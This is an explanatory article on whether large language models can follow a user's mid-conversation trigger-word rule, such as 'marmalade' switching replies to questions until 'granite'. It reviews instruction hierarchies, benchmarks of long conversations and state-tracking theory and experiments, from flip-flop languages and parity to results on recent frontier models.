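# Whether large language models can follow a new conversational rule, such as a trigger word that switches how they reply

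## What a trigger-word rule asks of a chatbot

A trigger-word rule is a user's instruction, given partway through a conversation, that a certain word will change how the chatbot must reply from then on. For example, a user might write, "When I write 'marmalade', answer only in questions until I write 'granite'." Most adults could follow this rule after hearing it once, with an occasional slip. It is less clear whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do the same. Such models learn to reply from an enormous number of examples, and presumably hardly any of those examples use "marmalade" as a signal to answer in questions. Some sceptics hold that models cannot follow such a rule at all.

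The marmalade rule is a mode switch, in which a trigger word or other event changes how the model must reply until something ends the change.

### Prediction, post-training and the transcript

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. If c stands for the text so far and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

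P(reply | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The marmalade rule can only work by shifting these probabilities. Once it applies, "Would" or "Have" has to become a more likely first word than "Sure" or "The".

Training sets the probabilities in two broad phases. In the first, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the errors. The resulting model will continue any text, and may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The second phase, post-training, turns it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes this phase as further training on texts laid out as conversations, in which the model plays only one participant, the assistant.

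Recipes for post-training vary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the largest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Alibaba first trained the models on worked examples of long reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third used examples of replies with and without written-out reasoning. A model that writes out intermediate thinking before its reply is called a reasoning model. The fourth stage was more reinforcement learning, on over 20 kinds of task, including instruction following. Post-training makes a model ready to do as users ask, but it also gives the model trained habits, which are the ways it replies without instructions to do otherwise. For the marmalade rule to work, the readiness to do as users ask has to override a habit.

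In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed while people chat, so the user's rule is stored only in the transcript, the text of the conversation so far, which the model rereads for each reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the service as "stateless" by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request. The developer can even write some of the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation between requests instead. Some chatbots also have a memory feature, which adds text from earlier conversations.

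ChatGPT can also lose text from a conversation. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritising the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI warns that the user may not know what was removed. A marmalade rule from the first message could be lost this way, and the model could not recover it, however capable it was.

Each message in the transcript has a label. A user message contains what the person typed, and a system message contains instructions from whoever runs the service, which the user usually can't see. OpenAI splits the system role between itself and outside developers. It ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages, and finally the style defaults it labels guidelines. A user's request for replies in the form of questions therefore overrides the default of answering in statements.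 Within one rank, a later instruction overrides an earlier one, so a user can cancel the trigger-word rule by writing "forget the marmalade rule". This is the intended behaviour, and OpenAI stated in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026.

### One rule, eight messages

Suppose the user's first message is the marmalade rule. The model can reply "Understood" because the message mentions the trigger only to explain it. The second message asks for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Canberra." The user then writes only "Marmalade", which turns the mode on, and a good reply might be "What would you like to talk about?" When the fourth message asks how long to boil an egg, the model replies "Do you like the yolk runny, and if so, would six minutes suit you?" The fifth asks whether granite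 worktops stain, and the model still replies with a question, "Did you know that unsealed granite can soak up oil?" The sixth message is "Granite.", and the model states that it is back to normal. The user next asks for a marmalade recipe, and the model gives one without using questions. The eighth message asks how long the jars will keep, and the model again answers with a statement.

Taken literally, "when I write 'marmalade'" covers the recipe request, since the user did write the word, but nearly anyone would see that this user wants to make marmalade and isn't giving the signal. The worktop question has the same problem in reverse. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the intent behind an instruction along with its literal wording, which favours giving the recipe. A tester still has to settle the point beforehand, for example by adding "on a line by itself" to the rule, or a model will lose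 marks for a defensible reading. The model could also ask, "Would you like the recipe, or are you switching me to questions?" That reply is acceptable on either reading, though it would be tiresome if the model gave it every time.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal assistants remember their users' preferences, makes a similar distinction for whole instructions. To count as a standing rule, a single sentence must contain both a directive and a marker of generality, such as "from now on" or "always". A rule inside quotation marks does not count, because the speaker is only repeating someone else's words. The marmalade sentence contains a directive, and "when … until" serves as the marker.

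*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) uses a restaurant search to distinguish standing rules from one-off requests. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a one-off request, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" applies to every later reply until the user updates or revokes it. Many tests of long conversations use standing rules that take effect as soon as the user states them. In an example from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a user organising a children's film festival begins by ruling out any film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and the test is whether the last reply still follows that rule.

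The marmalade rule has no effect until the trigger word appears, possibly after a long time. Rules like this are common enough in practice. In *Botender* (2025), people writing instructions for a community chatbot included rules such as offering a trivia question whenever someone says "im bored". But the trivia rule changes only one reply each time it is triggered, while a mode switch has to stay in effect afterward, as the film rule does.

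Mode switches differ in how they turn off. The marmalade rule is a set/reset rule, with one trigger for "on" and another for "off", so only the latest trigger matters. Writing "marmalade" three times in a row has the same effect as writing it once. The economics experiment *Choosing Complexity* (2026) gave participants a rule of this form: type x until you see b, then switch to y, and start over once you see a. If the events are a, b, a, b, b, the correct responses are x, x, y, x, y. In that experiment, the response changes one step after the event, whereas the reply to "Marmalade." should already be a question. A tester who leaves such details vague will count some correct replies as errors.

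A toggle rule uses one trigger for both directions: "Each time I write 'marmalade', switch between answering normally and answering only in questions." The correct mode depends on how many triggers have appeared, so the model should be asking questions after three and answering normally after four. If a model misses one "marmalade" under the set/reset rule, it is right again after the next trigger of either sort, but under the toggle rule it stays in the wrong mode until a second mistake cancels the first. Tracking the two kinds of rule also requires different computations from the network.

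### Seven demands and how each one fails

Following the rule through those eight messages takes several abilities, and a model can have some without the others.

| Demand | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Store the rule | The user asks what "marmalade" does, and the model describes a preserve |
| Notice the trigger | "Marmalade." gets a cheerful paragraph about breakfast |
| Avoid false alarms | The recipe request comes back as a string of questions |
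| Suppress the trained habit | "Great question! Do you like the yolk runny?" |
| Carry out the new behaviour | "What do you think?" in reply to everything |
| Keep it up | Questions for three replies, then a statement |
| Stop | "Granite." arrives and the questions go on |

A chatbot that fails to follow a rule can often still state it, a pattern called the recall-compliance gap. Zhu and Yuan tested this by making two copies of a conversation at a given point. In one copy they asked the model to restate the rule, and in the other they made an ordinary request to which the rule applied. Across seven models from 2026, the model could still state the rule in 70 of the 79 cases where it had failed to follow it. One weak model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 47 of those failures, but the proportion is similar without it (27 of 32). Asking a chatbot "do you remember the marmalade rule?" is therefore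 little help in predicting whether it will follow the rule.

Noticing the trigger is an example of what psychologists call prospective memory, which means remembering to act on an earlier intention at the right moment. The trigger is an ordinary word in an ordinary message, and the model has to connect it, without being prompted, to a rule that may have been given thousands of words earlier. If the model misses a trigger under a set/reset rule, every reply will be wrong until the next trigger.

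A model makes the opposite mistake, a false alarm, when it follows the rule although the trigger has not occurred or no longer applies. Tests that contain only true triggers cannot detect false alarms. If the rule is to reply in questions after a trigger word, a model that replied in questions from the first message would score very well on such a test.

Researchers can measure persistence, the share of the rules in force that a reply obeys. With only one rule, each reply scores either 0% or 100%. Zhu and Yuan report that models given rules about role or persona typically failed by slipping back into a generic assistant voice while still remembering the persona. "Granite" ends the mode but leaves the rule in place, so another "marmalade" should turn the questions back on. Relapse is when the model keeps obeying the rule after the user has withdrawn the rule itself.

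Suppressing a habitual way of replying may be the hardest demand, and some habits are harder to suppress than others. Answering only in questions seems to conflict with how most chatbots usually reply. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support users' control over their own affairs, models averaged 24.2% on asking clarifying questions when needed, and 12 of the older models scored under 10%. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models and people watched a student work through a problem and could step in to help. Models stepped in more often than people (94% against 74%) and much earlier, about a quarter of the way through the work instead of three quarters. They also revealed a nearly complete solution path about twice as often.

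The habit is changing, though. Four of the newest models in *HumanAgencyBench*, including GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81%, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes assistants that are beginning to ask for details before recommending a product or a trip. The marmalade rule is stricter, because the answer that follows a clarifying question must also be a question. Even the tutor in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which is instructed to guide a student with hints and never give the solution, would break the rule, because its reply makes two statements before asking a question.

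Models can keep a habit even when plainly told to drop it. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, asked six models for a final answer and nothing else. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction raised the share of answer-only replies from near zero to roughly 40%, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off completely. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The models had much less trouble with yes-or-no questions. The comparison with the marmalade rule is imperfect, because written-out reasoning helps a model reach the right answer, and a model should lose less by phrasing a known fact as a question. Still, the result is a reason to test a mode switch on requests that invite long explanations as well as on trivia.

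### Three ways for a rule to be new

People who doubt that models can follow such rules usually say the rules are out of distribution, that is, unlike the examples the model was trained on. "Out of distribution" can mean at least three things.

A rule may be new because its trigger word is unfamiliar. "When I write 'flurbish'" uses a string that may not appear in the model's training data. "Marmalade" and "granite" are ordinary words, so a rule that uses them is hardly new in this sense. Their familiarity could even make the rule harder to follow, because a word like "marmalade" is already strongly associated with breakfast.

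A rule may also combine familiar parts in a new way. The internet contains plenty of games in which players may speak only in questions, and plenty of instructions with the word "until", but probably no earlier case in which "marmalade" starts such a game and "granite" stops it. People outside the company that developed a model usually can't confirm this, because most developers don't publish their training data.

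Finally, a rule may be new in that it conflicts with a trained habit. This kind of newness is the easiest to check because it doesn't require seeing the training data. For *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tasks without mentioning a given rule and checked whether the replies followed it anyway. They kept a rule only if each of three judging models found that at least 70% of the replies broke it. Their example of a rule that models follow unasked is "Answer in proper English." They would surely have kept a rule like "Answer only in questions."

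A rule can be new in one of these three senses without being new in the others. For example, a rule that the model should become polite when it reads a made-up word uses new vocabulary but requires only ordinary behavior. Success with that rule would be little evidence that the model could follow the marmalade rule.

### Triggers that training builds in

Some developers train triggers into their models. For Qwen3, Alibaba's researchers added a "think" or "no think" flag to training conversations and matched each flag with replies that contained either long reasoning or a direct answer. In longer conversations, they inserted several flags at random and made each reply follow the most recent one. The model learned this set/reset rule through changes to its weights. *KAT-V1* (2025), a report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a similar pair of markers called "trigger tokens".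 In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers attached a flag to each user message so that the mode could change from turn to turn, and found explicit flags more reliable than subtler formatting cues.

A built-in trigger of this sort shows that a network can hold a mode and change it on cue, but not that a user can create a new trigger by describing it. Qwen3 learned its flags through a whole stage of training, while "marmalade" is defined by one sentence in the transcript. Evidence about one kind of trigger therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other, even when the behaviour looks identical.

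### Reliability per turn and over a whole conversation

One good reply after "Marmalade." is easy to demonstrate and doesn't prove much. Users care whether the rule holds for the whole conversation, and small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a model handles each turn (one user message and the reply to it) correctly with probability p, and that errors on different turns are independent. The chance of getting all n turns right is then pⁿ. At 98% per turn over 50 turns that is

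0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A model that follows the rule on 98% of turns gets through a 50-turn conversation without a mistake only about 36% of the time, though it makes just one mistake per conversation on average. At 95% per turn, the chance of finishing without a mistake is under 8%, and at 99% it is about 61%. To finish without a mistake nine times out of ten, the model needs about 99.8% per turn.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, so a statement that breaks the rule at turn 10 remains as an example of how to reply and may make another error more likely. For a given per-turn error rate, clustered errors leave more conversations error-free than independent errors would. If 2% of conversations went wrong on every turn and the rest were perfect, the per-turn success rate and the share of error-free conversations would both be 98%.

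Models may also make more errors as a conversation goes on. When Canaverde and colleagues gave eleven models one rule at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50. Their best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. Ten of the eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download but which tend to trail the best closed ones. Zhu and Yuan saw less decline in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance with rules about numbers, format and logic was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

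Per-turn scores also depend on the judge. Canaverde and colleagues used a language model, which accepted only 88.3% of replies written to obey a rule, so a chatbot that always followed the rule might have scored about 88%. The drop in score from the first turn to the last is therefore better evidence than the score on either turn.

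## Theory and state-machine tests: remembering which mode is on

To follow a mode switch, a model has to work out at every reply which mode is on. Computer scientists describe this kind of memory with a finite automaton, or state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by a table of rules. The marmalade rule gives a machine with two states, "normal" and "questions", so it needs only one bit of memory. Tests with such machines measure only whether a model can keep track of the state. The model doesn't have to decide whether a recipe request counts as a signal, or overcome a trained habit that conflicts with the rule.

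### One bit, two ways to update it

Each message acts as a function from the old mode to the new one. Ordinary messages leave the mode unchanged. Under the set/reset rule, "marmalade" sets the mode to "questions" and "granite" sets it to "normal", whatever the mode was before. The current mode therefore depends only on the latest trigger.

Under the toggle rule, "marmalade" exchanges the two modes, and an exchange erases nothing. Let xᵢ be 1 if message i is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. After t messages,

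mode = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) mod 2,

where 1 stands for "questions" and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. This remainder is the parity of the trigger count.

Suppose a 12-turn conversation has triggers at turns 2, 5 and 9. Under the set/reset rule, the triggers are "marmalade", "granite" and "marmalade", and under the toggle rule all three are "marmalade". Both rules give the same correct mode at every turn. Now suppose the machine misses the trigger at turn 5.

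| Turns | Correct mode | Set/reset, turn 5 missed | Toggle, turn 5 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal |
| 2–4 | questions | questions | questions |
| 5–8 | normal | questions (wrong) | questions (wrong) |
| 9–12 | questions | questions | normal (wrong) |

The set/reset machine gives four wrong replies and recovers at turn 9, while the toggle machine gives eight and would keep giving wrong replies after turn 12.

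*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gives an extreme example of a persistent error. A small model with a trained add-on read streams of 43,687 rearrangements of five items, while ordinary software kept track of the resulting order. Like a toggle, a rearrangement changes the current state without resetting it, so an earlier error carries forward. In one run of 299 streams, the model misread only one event, the 278th in its stream, and the recorded order was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

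Unlike these machines, a chatbot rereads the transcript for each reply, so a trigger that had no effect on reply 5 may still affect reply 6. A missed trigger causes lasting errors only if the model keeps missing it or infers the current mode from its own earlier replies.

### How attention could find the latest trigger

Nearly all current chatbots use a network design called the transformer, which processes the transcript in a stack of layers. Inside each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives every available token a relevance score s, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those tokens have to offer. The usual formula for the weights is the softmax:

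weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

In principle, one attention head can handle the set/reset rule. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) constructs an idealised head that attends only to the highest-scoring token. A token's score grows slightly with its position in the text, and only triggers get a large bonus. The head therefore attends to the latest trigger and passes on the mode it sets, either "questions" or "normal".

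A softmax attention head can't attend to one token exclusively. Suppose the latest trigger scores 5 points higher than every other token. It gets about 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens, but only about 1.5% among 10,000, and the rest goes to irrelevant text. For the trigger to keep the same share, its lead has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. A network can learn a larger lead, but training on short texts does little to encourage this.

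### Flip-flop languages: a simple task with rare errors

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, designed a task to test whether transformers actually learn this lookup. Their flip-flop language is named after an electronic circuit that stores one bit, and each string in it alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction "w" (write) stores the bit after it, "i" (ignore) leaves the stored bit alone, and "r" (read) must be followed by the bit most recently written. So "w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1" is a legal string, but changing its last symbol to 0 would make it illegal. In the marmalade rule, a write corresponds to a trigger, an ignore to any other message, and a read to a reply that has to be in the right mode.

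Each training string had 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions and their bits. Apart from the fixed first write and last read, 80% of instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. The main network was a six-layer transformer with 19 million weights, far smaller than any chatbot. Liu and colleagues then tested it on two rarer kinds of string. Sparse strings had 98% ignores, so writes came about 100 instructions apart instead of 10. Dense strings had only 10% ignores.

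Transformers could appear perfect on new strings of the familiar kind, but they made occasional errors, with no obvious pattern, on both of the rarer kinds. The error rate varied between networks that started from different random weights, and it rose and fell during a single training run. An LSTM, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory at each token, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training examples.

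Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. One of the better methods was attention sharpening, which penalises a network during training for spreading its attention over many tokens and cut errors by about a factor of ten. Making the network larger or training it for longer helped far less than changing the data. When the training set included sparse and dense strings, errors became much rarer, and 6 of 25 runs had none that the tests could detect. So transformers can represent the lookup, but ordinary training produced a version that worked well on familiar strings and slightly less well on unfamiliar ones.

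Liu and colleagues proposed two causes for these glitches. The first is the dilution described above, in which softmax attention spreads too thinly over long inputs. The second is how an attention head combines two parts of its score, one for whether a token is a write and one for how recent it is. In a simplified one-layer model, they proved that these parts must be kept exactly separate, or position can outweigh content and the head will put its full attention on the wrong token. Sharpening attention doesn't help with this and can make it worse. In one sharpened network, attention locked onto an early write. Liu and colleagues suspected that such glitches also explain some reasoning errors in full-sized chatbots, but they didn't test that.

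Later work has mostly addressed the recency part. Attention by itself ignores word order, so designers add a position signal, and the choice of signal matters a lot. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) introduced a signal that counts only the tokens a network has learned to mark as relevant. If it marks only writes, the latest write is always at position 1, however many ignores follow it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reported near-perfect scores on sparse and dense strings with ALiBi, an existing signal that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. *PaTH Attention* (2025) includes a proof that two layers are enough with another design. The first layer ties each bit to the instruction before it, and the second finds the latest write.

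*First Passage Attention* (2026) repeated the task with strings of 256 symbols and very small one-layer networks. Standard attention with RoPE, a widely used position signal, never got below 1% error in 15 runs, while the paper's own design and an existing variant called FoX did so in all 15. Unlike chatbots, which have dozens of layers, the standard network had only one, and it probably failed partly because there was no earlier layer to link bits to instructions.

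### Why counting triggers is harder

The toggle rule is harder for a network to follow because changing whether any one message is a trigger reverses the correct mode, even in a conversation of a thousand messages. Under the set/reset rule, the same change usually makes no difference because a later trigger overrides it.

An attention head can count triggers by giving equal weight to every message, which yields the fraction of messages that are triggers. In 1,000 messages, 500 triggers give 0.500 and 501 give 0.501, and these correspond to opposite modes. As the text grows, such fractions get closer together, and a network that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits will eventually be unable to distinguish them.

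Theorists compare transformers with circuits of a fixed number of layers, because a transformer also applies a fixed number of layers to each token. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) sets out the classic result that, on random inputs, shallow circuits built from AND and OR gates do barely better than chance at parity, and their small advantage shrinks almost exponentially as the input gets longer. Adding majority gates, which detect whether more than half their inputs are on, lets the circuit count, and parity becomes easy. Whether parity is "impossible for transformers" therefore depends on how precisely one assumes they compute.

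Petty and colleagues sort state-tracking problems into four levels. They build on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that every finite state machine can be broken down into a few basic parts. The middle column below gives a chat rule for each level.

| Kind of update | A chat rule that needs it | Idealised transformer that can track it at any length |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | "After 'marmalade', ask questions for good" | Fixed number of digits |
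| Overwrite | The set/reset rule | Digits grow with the logarithm of length |
| Count in a cycle | The toggle rule | Digits grow with the logarithm of length |
| Exchange contents | Five code words, each with a reply style, and messages that swap two words' styles | None of fixed depth, if a standard conjecture holds |

Their construction for the toggle rule needs eight layers of idealised attention, which averages over all the top-scoring tokens. It is not known whether ordinary softmax attention can do the same with equally precise numbers. Using extra digits only in the attention step isn't enough to handle everything that can be built by chaining set/reset rules together.

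The best-known impossibility claim comes from the last row. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. Fixed-depth transformers have been proved to solve only problems in the class TC⁰, even if their numerical precision grows with the logarithm of input length. TC⁰ is conjectured to be smaller than NC¹. If it is, no such network can track five shuffled items over inputs of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. Neither form of the marmalade rule requires that ability, so the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot must fail at it. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. For conversations with at most 50 triggers, some fixed network gets every case right, and experiments would have to show whether a given chatbot contains one.

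Even when a transformer can compute parity in theory, it may not learn to do so in training. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses parity as a test case because the rule is simple to state, yet transformers trained on short strings have trouble extending it to longer ones.

### What networks learn instead of counting step by step

A person would probably track a toggle by flipping it in their head each time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for a step-by-step method like this in transformers and didn't find it. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia networks, which are small by current standards, on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Each network learned one of two other methods.

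In the first, called an associative scan, each layer combines neighbouring blocks of turns. For example, in an eight-turn conversation under the toggle rule, with triggers at turns 2 and 5, the first layer combines turns 1 and 2 into "flip", turns 3 and 4 into "keep", turns 5 and 6 into "flip", and turns 7 and 8 into "keep". The second layer combines these into "flip" for turns 1 to 4 and "flip" for turns 5 to 8. The third combines the two flips into "keep", so the mode after turn 8 is normal. Three layers cover 2³ = 8 turns and seven cover 128, so the required depth grows slowly with length. The method works because the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result, as long as their order stays the same.

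In the second method, the network first computed parity, which is whether a rearrangement consists of an even or an odd number of two-item swaps. Some heads in the early layers attended specifically to the odd rearrangements. This step is the same computation as the toggle rule. The network then worked out the rest of the arrangement with something like the scan. Which method a network learned depended mainly on its design and starting weights, but the order of the training examples could make the difference between otherwise identical networks.

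Both methods were accurate on sequences up to about the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. Networks that used the plain scan tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether chatbots use either method on ordinary language.

Petty and colleagues saw a similar limit after training networks of 275 million weights on 8 to 256 updates. Transformers with RoPE handled overwriting at up to about ten times the training length before they got worse, while transformers without a position signal got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that carries a memory forward like the LSTM, stayed perfect on both overwriting and cyclic counting at up to 64,000 updates. Hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and transformers did nearly as well. The weakness is therefore a feature of attention more than of neural networks in general,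 and some newer language models already combine attention with a carried memory.

### Writing the steps down

The limits on fixed depth apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes text between the question and the answer makes many passes, and each one can read what the earlier ones wrote. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the efficient procedure for parity, which keeps one running bit and looks at each input once. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with room for only two tokens, the last state and the new input, can imitate any finite state machine. Each pass only has to look up one entry in a table. For the toggle rule, a reasoning model could write "triggers at turns 2, 5 and 9, so three, so questions" before it replies.

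Writing out the steps helps a lot in practice. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 49.6% on parity without written reasoning, about the same as guessing, and 76.5% with it. A model of similar size, trained specifically on the paper's tasks, reached 98.3% while writing about a sixth as much, so accuracy evidently also depends on how orderly the written procedure is.

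Lee found a sharper contrast between answers with and without visible reasoning when the task was to track rearrangements of five items. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B usually reported the latest rearrangement as if it were the result, and after two rearrangements it was right in only 3 of 100 trials. With reasoning, it was right in 96 of 100. It also made no errors in 50 trials each at 16 and 32 rearrangements, and got the final order right in 24 of 25 trials at 64. At 256, it got the whole sequence right in one of four trials. Reasoning used about 230 to 250 tokens per rearrangement at the moderate lengths.

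### Earlier replies as a record of the mode

In a conversation, the model's own replies record the mode, even when it does no reasoning. If the last reply was a question and the new message contains no trigger, the next reply should also be a question. Under the toggle rule, this means the model doesn't need to count triggers. It only has to identify the old mode from its last reply and switch if the new message is a trigger.

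Earlier replies don't always show which mode is on, because a model in normal mode sometimes asks a clarifying question, which looks just like a reply in the other mode. Relying on earlier replies also carries errors forward. If the model misses the trigger at turn 5 and asks a question, that question becomes evidence at turn 6 that the questions should continue.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's earlier errors lead to later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and report the new total. Almost any model can do this once. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15.

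To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the transcripts, replacing some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the score measured only whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, right or wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them. But they too got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its input, since a model trained to continue text may treat past mistakes as a pattern to continue.

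Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. The software also removes old reasoning from the transcript, which may have made each turn depend less on earlier ones. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but a chatbot can't do that with a marmalade rule, because the deleted turns may contain the rule or its latest trigger. For a mode switch, it is safer to work out the mode from the user's messages and give little weight to the style of the last reply.

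Unrelated text can also damage a written record. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model wrote down a counter at every step and read it back at the next. Inserted blocks of unrelated text harmed the counter far more than they harmed the model's work on the current item.

### Chat models running arbitrary machines

Unlike these tasks, *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tests whether a chatbot can follow a new table of rules for many turns. The states were nouns such as "cat" and "desk", and the actions were adjectives such as "red" and "fast". A system message listed every transition, such as "red" leading from "cat" to "desk". The user then sent actions turn by turn, and the model had to name the resulting state after each one. Knowing what the words mean doesn't help with such a table, so this is close to a pure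 test of following rules that combine familiar words in new ways.

With four states and five actions, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but even the best, Qwen3-235B, was correct in only about 50% of runs after 50 turns. This measure is strict because a run counts as correct only if every turn so far has been right. If errors are independent, 50% corresponds to about 98.6% accuracy per turn.

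Samiei and colleagues tested models on two machines with 80 transitions each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 50% on the first and 100% on the second, and Qwen3-235B also did better on the second. Remembering one of 40 states was apparently easy. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to find the right rule, because in the two-state machine they had to pick one line from 40 that looked nearly the same.

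A mode switch also has two states but only one or two triggers, so it should resemble the easy machine more than the hard one. Adding a dozen similarly worded triggers would make it more like the hard one. The tested models also named the current state at the end of every turn and could read it back later, an advantage that a chatbot under the marmalade rule lacks.

When each message contained two actions instead of one, accuracy collapsed on the machine with four states and five actions. The model had to work out an intermediate state that never appeared in the transcript. With reasoning switched on, it could write that state down, and accuracy largely recovered, though Samiei and colleagues report that reasoning did not prevent failures on more complex machines. A user who writes "marmalade, no wait, granite, actually marmalade" gives the model the same kind of problem.

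Results of this kind go out of date quickly. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on a task in which three people standing in a line swap places. The models had to say which side of one person another was standing on. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap and 54% after one, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o, without being told to reason in writing, was right at least 96% of the time after every number of swaps from one to ten. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time when it answered directly and 84% when it wrote out its reasoning.

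### Long procedures and the models of late 2026

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sequences in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 open-weight models a list of arithmetic steps, each using the results of earlier steps, and asked for the final number. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The models ranged in size from 1.5 billion weights to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5), and none was a commercial frontier model.

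Only part of this decline comes from losing track. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, and many outputs contained no usable answer. State-tracking errors, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest. Multiplication and division produced enormous numbers in some procedures, but accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every number stayed below 100, so large numbers don't explain the whole decline.

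*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a purer case of failing to keep track, in Qwen3 models that learned to search through graphs. In about two thirds of first errors, the model updated the state correctly but then marked a new state as already visited, or a visited state as new. Supplying the right label at that one step raised the share of fully correct searches by 28 percentage points.

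The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from StateBench, the test that Petty and colleagues built around their four levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on writing once and on overwriting (the level of the set/reset rule). They fell to chance on both cyclic counting (the level of the toggle rule) and exchanging contents when inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theoretical distinction between set/reset and toggle rules thus appears in models released in September 2026, although the cyclic tasks involved additions modulo 100 and were harder than a two-way toggle.

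Some of that failure may come from limits on output. Lee ran StateBench items of 32,000 tokens with a cap of 16,384 tokens per answer. Opus 5.5 finished only 17 of the 30 cyclic items, but got all 17 right. The cap does not explain GPT-6 Sol's low score, because it finished 28 items and got only one right. With four times the cap and more reasoning effort, it got 4 of 30. When the models could write and run a program instead, Opus got all 30 right and Sol got 25.

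In November 2026, Lee also gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times, and asked where everyone ended up. If the conjecture holds, no fixed-depth transformer can solve this kind of problem at every length without written steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest documents by reasoning. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. The other four models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, solved none, although answering "nobody moved" every time would have been right once. Sonnet typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning per document, or 28 per swap. Five documents are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the best models can track a changing state through far more updates than a conversation with a trigger word would contain.

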